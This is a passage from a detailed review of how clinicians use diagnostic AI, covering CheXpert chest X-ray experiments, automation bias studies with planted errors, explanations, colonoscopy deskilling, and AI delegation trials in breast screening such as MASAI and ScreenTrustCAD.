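In this case, automation neglect makes the error smaller. A radiologist who made the same mistake about the evidence but gave the algorithm full weight would end at 50%. Training radiologists to trust the algorithm more, without teaching them about the overlap, would make this diagnosis worse.

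The same thing seems to have happened in the experiment. The panel found the two main conditions in only about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 40% is well above the average patient's risk and looks like a warning. After seeing predictions between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities, whereas the ideal reader would have lowered them.

To test this explanation, the researchers had to estimate the correct value of each prediction, so they trained a separate statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and CheXpert's output. They then compared three versions of the formula. The version with signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treat predictions as independent evidence, fitted much better than the two in which they allow for the overlap.

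They also sorted the cases by how the independent value compared with the correct one:

- In 22.5% of cases, the two values pointed in opposite directions. Seeing the prediction increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042.
- In 25.1% of cases, they pointed in the same direction and the independent value was no larger than the correct one. The average error fell by 0.095.
- In the other 52.4%, they pointed in the same direction but the independent value was too large. The average error rose by 0.032.

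The ideal reader would have improved in all three groups. For predictions near zero, the radiologists improved and on average revised their probabilities downwards. The researchers considered whether radiologists only ever revise upwards, perhaps because they fear lawsuits, but that cannot explain this improvement.

The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for the exact weights. In one check, the researchers first adjusted the radiologists' own probabilities to match how often the panel found each condition. The version with signal dependence neglect still fitted best, but b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, which left hardly any automation neglect. The formula also understates the effects it explains, implying a fall in average error of only 0.018 for the cases where it actually fell by 0.095. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

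### Which radiologists benefit

About 48% of the radiologists in the modelling groups improved on average when they saw the predictions. If a hospital could identify them beforehand, it could show the predictions only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for traits that would identify these radiologists, using data on 140 of the participants and 15 findings.

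Neither years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, nor prior use of AI tools predicted which radiologists benefited from the algorithm. Surprisingly, less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more than accurate ones, even though they had more room to improve.

Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between readers' skill and their improvement when they measured the two on different sets of cases. Measuring both on the same cases produced a strong correlation, which made weaker readers appear to benefit greatly. That apparent benefit came from chance variation in the scores, which also complicates the mammography finding about the six most skilled readers.

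The accuracy of the individual prediction mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 100, radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when CheXpert's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's average. When CheXpert was off by more than 80 points, which rarely happened, the radiologists' average error rose by about 17 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists have trouble telling good predictions from bad ones. A hospital cannot use this result directly to decide when to show a prediction, because it does not know in advance how wrong the prediction is.

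Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data on all 227 radiologists to see whether they knew how accurate they were. Martin counted a probability above 50% as a yes and compared each radiologist's average confidence with the share of their answers that matched the panel. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average is perfectly calibrated if 90% of their answers are right, and has a gap of ten points if only 80% are.

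Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated gained more from the algorithm. Calibration one standard deviation better was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points in accuracy. That is small in absolute terms, but nearly as large as the average gain on this measure, which was 0.52 points (from 90.1% to 90.6%). Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more, as one would expect, since they had more room to improve.

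Calibration had almost exactly zero association with improvement until Martin also took accuracy into account. This is probably because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated, and one of these traits was associated with larger gains while the other was associated with smaller ones, so the two offset each other. A hospital that selected radiologists by calibration alone would therefore have no reason to expect better results.

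Martin's finding is also fragile. The link with calibration was not statistically significant among the 159 radiologists who read each patient only once, among the 33 in Vietnam, or with a different measure of calibration. It fits the fact-checking result that overconfidence makes people underuse advice. But the study found only associations, so it does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would help them use an algorithm.

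### Delegating cases to the algorithm or the radiologist

Even if a hospital cannot tell which radiologists will benefit, it can sort cases by the algorithm's prediction. To find the best rule for doing this, Agarwal and colleagues used the experiment to estimate, for each level of CheXpert's prediction, how much errors would cost if the algorithm decided alone, if a radiologist decided without the prediction, and if a radiologist decided with it. They added $10 per patient for a radiologist's time and chose the arrangement with the lowest total cost. From the radiologists' recommendations, they estimated that a false alarm was typically half as costly as a missed diagnosis.

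How best to divide cases between radiologists and the algorithm depends on the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis. That cost is unknown, so the analysis covers a range of values. For airspace opacity, the algorithm should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than about $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to 51%. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the algorithm's prediction.

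The other 49% of cases stay with the algorithm even when a miss is so expensive that $10 of a radiologist's time hardly matters, because on those cases the algorithm alone makes errors that cost less than those of a radiologist or a team. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, this rule reduces the cost of errors and saves about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

Ideal readers, by contrast, would never be worse off for seeing a prediction, so the rule would give the algorithm's output to a person whenever it involved one. The case for keeping radiologist and algorithm apart therefore depends on the mistakes that radiologists now make, and it would weaken if training could correct them. The calculation uses the experimental results directly, so the case does not rely on the updating formula.

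The calculation covers one condition at a time, although a real X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read delegated cases as they read the cases in the experiment. If they knew the algorithm had already removed the easy cases, they might expect more disease or work differently.

In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was again to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give uncertain cases to people, but this time to show those people the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit, so in both experiments most of the gain came from dividing the cases between the AI and people.

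Some doctors now favour this kind of arrangement. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the X-ray experiment, and the physician Eric Topol call for clearly separating the roles of AI systems and radiologists. Other researchers have tested ways of dividing cases in cancer screening.

### The panel, the algorithm's age and the lack of practice

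One objection to the experiment is that the panel's verdict is only expert opinion. Agarwal and colleagues reply that many chest conditions have no definitive test, and that doctors order the existing tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill, so follow-up results would be missing for the patients whose disease nobody suspected. But five radiologists can all make the same mistake. The panel also saw the clinical history, which put CheXpert at a disadvantage.

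CheXpert's rank among the radiologists depends heavily on the standard used to judge accuracy. When the researchers replaced the panel with the pooled opinions of the participants, its rank fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and the 48th. Under the original panel, its rank also varied by condition, from the 42nd percentile for edema (fluid in the lungs) to the 89th for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). The claim that the algorithm beats most radiologists is therefore less certain than the 78th-percentile figure suggests. A lower rank would also weaken the case for letting it decide alone for half the patients.

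The finding that predictions do not help on average holds up better. With five other ways of setting the standard or limiting the cases, the change in average error ranged from a decrease of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019. The largest increase came from using the participants' own readings of the X-ray alone as the standard. This standard is somewhat unfair to the algorithm, because a radiologist who moves from the usual human opinion towards CheXpert will often count as wrong.

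Another objection is that CheXpert is old, published in 2019, and in the experiment it supplied only probabilities, without explaining them or showing where on the image the problem was. A better algorithm might well help radiologists more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* supports this with a theoretical model in which a person and an algorithm rely on partly the same information and the person counts it twice. In the model, a weak algorithm does harm, but a strong enough one can outweigh the double counting. The lack of augmentation may therefore be specific to algorithms of CheXpert's quality. Synergy is harder to achieve, because a better algorithm is also harder to improve on.

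Newer systems do more than give probabilities. The one described in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) drafts a report on a CT scan and writes out its reasoning. In a small test, radiologists' average time per scan fell from about 26 minutes to 13. They liked the tool but said it had not found anything they had missed, and the test did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The test also cannot show how written reasoning affects radiologists' judgment. It might help them recognize that the software is describing a shadow they have already considered, or it might make the same evidence more persuasive the second time.

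The participants also had little practice with CheXpert, although about 60% had used other AI tools in radiology. The Vietnamese group provides limited evidence on whether practice helps. Each member read 120 cases with the predictions over at least six weeks, and the effect of the predictions on their accuracy did not clearly improve from one session to the next. Radiologists who use a tool every day for years might still learn when to rely on it.

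Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that had introduced an FDA-cleared tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, although some still rejected about half. Practice evidently changes how much weight radiologists give an algorithm. But the researchers had no independent diagnosis for most of the scans, so they could not tell whether the radiologists had learned that the flags were usually right or had developed automation bias.

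## What clinicians do when the algorithm is wrong

Hospital records like those on the clot detector cannot separate automation bias from well-founded trust. Researchers have tried to isolate automation bias by giving clinicians wrong advice, but most of these experiments do not quite measure it.

### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

Automation bias means giving an algorithm's output too much weight relative to one's own judgement. Some medical papers use the term more loosely, for any case where a clinician follows wrong advice. This looser use is a problem because a clinician who sensibly relies on a good algorithm will also follow some of its errors.

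Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a patient has pneumonia at 20%, and an algorithm then flags pneumonia. The algorithm flags patients with pneumonia nine times as often as patients without it, and it uses information the doctor has not already taken into account. The odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%, so the doctor should now think pneumonia more likely than not. About three in ten such patients will not have pneumonia, and the doctor would have been right about them without the algorithm, but these errors are bad luck rather than automation bias. If the algorithm flagged patients with pneumonia only twice as often as those without it, the probability would be 33%, and a doctor who then thought pneumonia more likely than not would be showing automation bias.

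To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how clinicians would have decided similar cases without the algorithm, how they respond to both correct and wrong advice, and how accurate they had reason to think the algorithm was. A clinician who has good grounds to believe the algorithm is right 95% of the time, and who follows it into a planted error, may still be weighing its advice well. Counting how often clinicians follow the algorithm is therefore not enough. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations based on measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians.

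### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers simulated a new AI product that suggested a category for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed it was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

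| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions clearly had a large influence at every level of experience. It is harder to say whether that influence was too large, because the comparison includes no unaided readings. The differences by experience are also ambiguous, because weaker readers have good reason to rely more on a tool that has just been right ten times in a row. One would expect this pattern even if nobody were biased.

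A 2025 trial in Pakistan has the same gap. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

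Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since the second group received wrong advice in only half of the cases, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average.

The paper attributes the difference to automation bias, but no group worked without ChatGPT. The trial therefore shows only that physicians do better with good advice than with partly bad advice, which would be true even if they weighed advice perfectly. The participants had no way of knowing that half of the recommendations were wrong, and a physician who trusted ChatGPT-4o as much as its usual performance warranted would have followed some of the wrong ones. The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, because every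 participant had taken it.

According to The Hospitalist, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians diagnosed two patients alone and then six with an AI model's predictions. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the researchers had systematically biased the predictions for three of those six. Clinicians were 73% accurate alone. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3 points, mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

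These clinicians were therefore less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes the same result in a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. This result does not prove automation bias in the strict sense, because following a generally good adviser would also lower accuracy on the cases where the adviser is wrong.

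Planted errors may also differ from the ones a real tool makes. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham instead collected mammograms that a commercial tool had got wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on the study, published in July 2026. Ten readers assessed 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Missing cancers in this way is an error of omission, which the review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines as a failure to act because the AI gave no prompt. Older software caused similar errors when it left out a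 mark.

On 14 healthy women's mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Chen's team suggests that readers may dismiss false prompts, but ignoring the prompts would have left specificity unchanged. Low scores may have reassured the readers. In one of these cases, the tool displayed three prompts with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who marked something suspicious fell from six to two. Alternatively, the readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity, and it would explain part of the fall in sensitivity on missed cancers.

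### When errors are rarer than in the experiments

The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in half of the cases for the misled group in Pakistan, and in 47% of the cases in Chen's experiment. Researchers include this many errors so that they have enough to study. A tool worth using in a hospital should be wrong less often, so the average results of these experiments overstate the harm from using one.

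Jabbour's figures allow a rough correction because they include the effects of both good and bad predictions. If a share p of predictions comes from the biased model and the rest from the standard one, accuracy changes by an average of 2.9(1 − p) − 11.3p percentage points. For clinicians who also saw the model's explanations, the two effects were +4.4 and −9.1 percentage points.

| Share of predictions from the biased model | Average change without explanations | Average change with explanations |
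|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | −4.2 points | −2.4 points |
| 20% | +0.1 points | +1.7 points |
| 10% | +1.5 points | +3.1 points |
| 5% | +2.2 points | +3.7 points |

Without explanations, the model does more harm than good only if more than about a fifth of its predictions are biased. The share of biased predictions is not quite the same as the error rate, since a standard model also makes some mistakes and a biased one can still be right.

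However, a favourable average can hide serious harm to some patients. Axios gives the example of a model that learns to underdiagnose heart disease in women because doctors underdiagnosed it in the training data. Real errors of this kind repeatedly affect the same group. If that group makes up a tenth of all patients, a hospital's overall accuracy could rise by 1.5 points while accuracy for the group fell by 11 points.

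Rarer algorithm errors also change which of the clinicians' mistakes matter most. Suppose that the inexperienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment used a tool that was right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and that they responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment. They would give a wrong rating in about 40 of the 50 cases where the tool was wrong and about 193 of the 950 where it was right. Almost five times as many of their mistakes would come from departing from correct suggestions as from failing to correct wrong ones. The ratio is probably lower in practice, because readers who used such an accurate tool would learn to disagree with it less.

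A clinician who accepts every yes-or-no output is exactly as accurate as the algorithm alone. Deference can therefore lower a team's accuracy below what the clinician would achieve without the algorithm, but not below the algorithm's own accuracy.

This correction assumes that clinicians catch the same share of errors when errors are rare, but they may well catch a smaller share. Someone who sees one error a month has less reason to look for errors than someone who sees several an hour. A long run of correct outputs may also have the same effect as the ten correct suggestions that opened the BI-RADS experiment, but more strongly.

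### Explanations

One popular remedy is to show clinicians what the algorithm's predictions are based on, so that they can see when a prediction has a bad basis. Jabbour and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions. Images highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced their biased models' predictions, and those parts were plainly irrelevant. Michigan Engineering gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice and disregard the predictions, but the explanations only reduced the loss of accuracy from 11.3 to 9.1 points.

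Explanations of this type also seem to add little when the algorithm is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an algorithm's prediction and 88.5% when the algorithm also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

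Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which a doctor might find easier to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 published cases each. One group worked alone, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats. All the errors in the advice were GPT-4's own. In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

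| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the unaided group | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

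Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Their advantage over that group seems to come from getting better advice and following it more often when it was right. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right (94% against 91%), which does not suggest they were checking the reasoning closely.

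GPT-4's accuracy varied with the format, so the researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well in all three formats, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because too few cases remained.

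A ranked list of diagnoses can do harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees five possibilities may stop thinking of others. That would be a serious weakness, because the list omitted the correct diagnosis in a fifth of the cases.

### Warnings and judging before seeing the advice

A simpler remedy is to warn clinicians that the advice may be wrong. Whether this would help in a clinic depends on how often the advice is wrong there, and on whether the warnings single out doubtful advice or make clinicians doubt all of it.

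If a general warning led clinicians to correct an extra 20% of wrong outputs and wrongly change an extra 2% of right ones, accuracy would rise by nine points in an experiment where half of the outputs are wrong. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would fall by 0.9 points. A warning that appears only when the algorithm is unsure could avoid this problem. Dratsch's suggested safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* include a similar measure, showing the probability of each output, as well as making users feel accountable for their decisions.

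Hospitals could also have clinicians record an opinion before they see the algorithm's output. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it.

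Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were more independent of it. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the output at once. But they hardly used the output, changing only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers and 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The delay seems to have replaced too much reliance on the AI with too little, since the AI alone was 94% accurate and the two groups were 90% and 91% accurate.

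On the findings where the reference standard was most reliable, radiologists who judged first were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were 94% accurate, compared with 96% for the others. If these differences are real, judging first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings. However, an experiment with 19 people is too small to establish differences of this size, and the researchers deliberately chose X-rays on which experts disagreed.

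The effect on deference has appeared elsewhere. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, particularly when it came with a language model's explanation. It recommends that doctors think for themselves first. Spitzer and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from research on diagnostic software, in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little effect. Both can be right, because an early suggestion has more influence, and whether that helps depends on the quality of the suggestion.

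### Loss of skill

All of these remedies assume that clinicians can recognise an error when they look for one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, raised the possibility that using AI weakens this ability. It examined four centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. The software then ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

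The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

This was a before-and-after comparison with no group of centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection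 time, so they could not check whether the doctors hurried. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, more than on AI-free days but less than the 28.4% before the software arrived, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials have found that such software increases detection, so one would expect a rate above 28.4% if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the skills of the doctors in the comparison group. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was also almost unchanged on AI-free days.

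Even if AI caused the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe another possibility, "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool reliably does it and shift their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the tool fails.

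In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. Later evidence is mixed at best. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, treats the study as a reassuring sign that doctors who use the software learn from it.

If skill loss is real, clinicians would correct fewer of an algorithm's errors, because they have to see what it missed. In the earlier example of an algorithm with 90% accuracy, a clinician who corrected 40% of its errors and wrongly overrode 3% of its correct outputs raised accuracy by 1.3 points. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the clinician's ability to correct errors fell by the same proportion, to about 32%, the gain would shrink to 0.5 points, and below 27% it would disappear. No study has measured whether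 unaided detection and the ability to correct an algorithm decline together. The Polish researchers counted what doctors found with the software off, not how many of its misses they caught with it on.

A less skilled clinician might also become more deferential and wrongly override fewer correct outputs. If the share wrongly overridden fell from 3% to 2%, the gain would return to about 1.4 points. A hospital that measured only its results with the software running could therefore see no change while its doctors became less able to work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separately auditing performance with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

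## Dividing cases between clinician and algorithm in cancer screening

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians saw the algorithm's output on every case and could override it. Under delegation, a rule instead sends each case to the algorithm, a person or both, usually according to the algorithm's confidence.

A clinician who sees every output can correct any of the algorithm's errors but can also introduce errors where the algorithm was right. Neither can happen in cases left to the algorithm alone. Delegating cases to the algorithm therefore improves accuracy if clinicians would have introduced more errors in those cases than they corrected. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this was true of about half of their chest X-rays.

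Breast screening is an obvious place to try delegation. European programmes pay two radiologists to read every mammogram, and more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer. A programme can also vary how many people read each mammogram, rather than choosing between full human reading and none.

### From a score to a number of readers

The software scores each mammogram for how suspicious it looks. The programme sets one or more score thresholds in advance, using old mammograms with known outcomes. If the score is below the lowest threshold, the woman gets a normal result and no radiologist looks at the images. One radiologist reads mammograms in the middle range, and two read those above the top threshold. If a reader sees something suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most programmes that have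 tried delegation use only some of these routes.

The lowest threshold is the contentious one. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports AI scores from 1 to 10 for 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, which makes it possible to calculate how many of these cancers a programme would miss if radiologists did not read low-scoring mammograms.

| Scores left unread | Healthy women's mammograms left unread | Cancers lost, of the 949 found at screening |
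|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 41% | 6 |
| 1 to 5 | 58% | 15 |
| 1 to 7 | 73% | 26 |

Leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 5 unread would eliminate more than half of the reading and miss 1.6% of the cancers. Another 74 cancers with those scores were interval cancers. Radiologists had already cleared those women, so leaving their mammograms unread would not have changed their screening results.

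*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation with two thresholds, one for skipping review by radiologists and another for offering extra tests, such as an MRI scan, to women whom two radiologists had cleared.

In 2022 Christian Leibig and colleagues simulated a similar rule, called decision referral, with software from the Berlin company Vara. The algorithm handles the cases it confidently classes as normal or highly suspicious and refers the rest to a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the algorithm alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, slightly below the average radiologist's 87%. The combination did better than either alone, a result known as synergy. An algorithm that is worse than radiologists overall can still be better on the cases where it is confident. But the simulation compared the combination with a weaker standard than normal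 practice. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, notes that it used only the first reader's decisions, whereas German screening normally uses two.

The algorithm's confidence is also an imperfect guide to who should decide, because a case that is hard for the algorithm may be just as hard for a radiologist. Dvijotham and colleagues at Google addressed this in 2023 with a method called CoDoC. It learns from past cases for which the algorithm's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis are known. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the algorithm or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it sends new cases in that range to whichever is. In a simulation with British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers.

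Both results come from stored cases and use decisions that radiologists made under the old system. Radiologists may read differently when they know that software has already sorted the cases, so the rules also need testing in live screening.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden used a cautious form of delegation in which a radiologist still read every mammogram (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*). Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The readers could see the score. If it was 8 or above, they could also see marks on suspicious spots after a first look without them. They were told to recall the women with the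 highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The control group had ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the final results for the 105,934 women. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

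| | With the algorithm | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with the algorithm. After about 80,000 women had been screened, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in the group with the algorithm and 83,231 in the control group.

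The trial does not show that the algorithm reduced interval cancers, though news reports concentrated on them. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* is typical. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts behind the percentage, which are 82 interval cancers with the algorithm and 93 without it. If the two methods were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of around 13 (the square root of 82 + 93), so a difference of 11 is unremarkable.

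The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least this large would appear about 41% of the time if there were no real difference.

The researchers designed the trial to test whether the new method would produce at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, a margin they had decided beforehand was acceptable. The upper limit of 18% falls just inside it.

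The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, so it doesn't show that the algorithm prevented many interval cancers. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the algorithm and 262 without it. If the algorithm group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

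If all of those 76 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Many would probably have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a slow cancer early may save a life or lead to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel takes the favourable view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round would help settle the question.

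MASAI is still the best evidence that a redesigned workflow can do at least as well as two radiologists with far less work. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because the triage, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% were introduced together. For about nine in ten women in the algorithm group, the software did not put the mammogram in its top category and a single radiologist read it. The trial cannot show how much that radiologist added, because it had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

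### The algorithm as the only first reader

In the ScreenTrustCAD study, an algorithm served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. An examination went to a consensus meeting if any of the three readers flagged it. The researchers knew which readers had flagged each examination, so they could work out what would have happened with different sets of first readers.

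| First readers | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the algorithm | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The algorithm | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the algorithm | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

With the algorithm as the only first reader, the hospital would have found almost as many cancers as with two radiologists and recalled 47% fewer women. With the algorithm and one radiologist, it would have found 15 more cancers than with the algorithm alone, but recalled 680 more women who did not have cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer.

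Although the totals are similar, different women benefit. The algorithm flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, but it missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged. Under the algorithm-only rule, those 23 women would have received a normal result.

Radiologists at the consensus meetings dismissed nearly three-quarters of the algorithm's flags, so the study did not fully test the algorithm alone. If every flag had led to a recall, the hospital would have recalled 3,162 women, almost twice as many as with two radiologists. The algorithm would have made the final decision only when it cleared a woman. The good result therefore applies to a division of labour in which software clears most women and radiologists check the rest.

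These figures might not hold if a hospital adopted the rule. Participants in the meetings had information about the radiologists' readings that they would not have had with the algorithm as the only first reader. Dembrower and colleagues think this led participants to dismiss some of the algorithm's correct flags, because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing. A radiologist's agreement may also have led them to keep some correct flags they would otherwise have dismissed. The study followed up only women whom a radiologist or the algorithm had flagged, so it couldn't measure sensitivity or count interval cancers.

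### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

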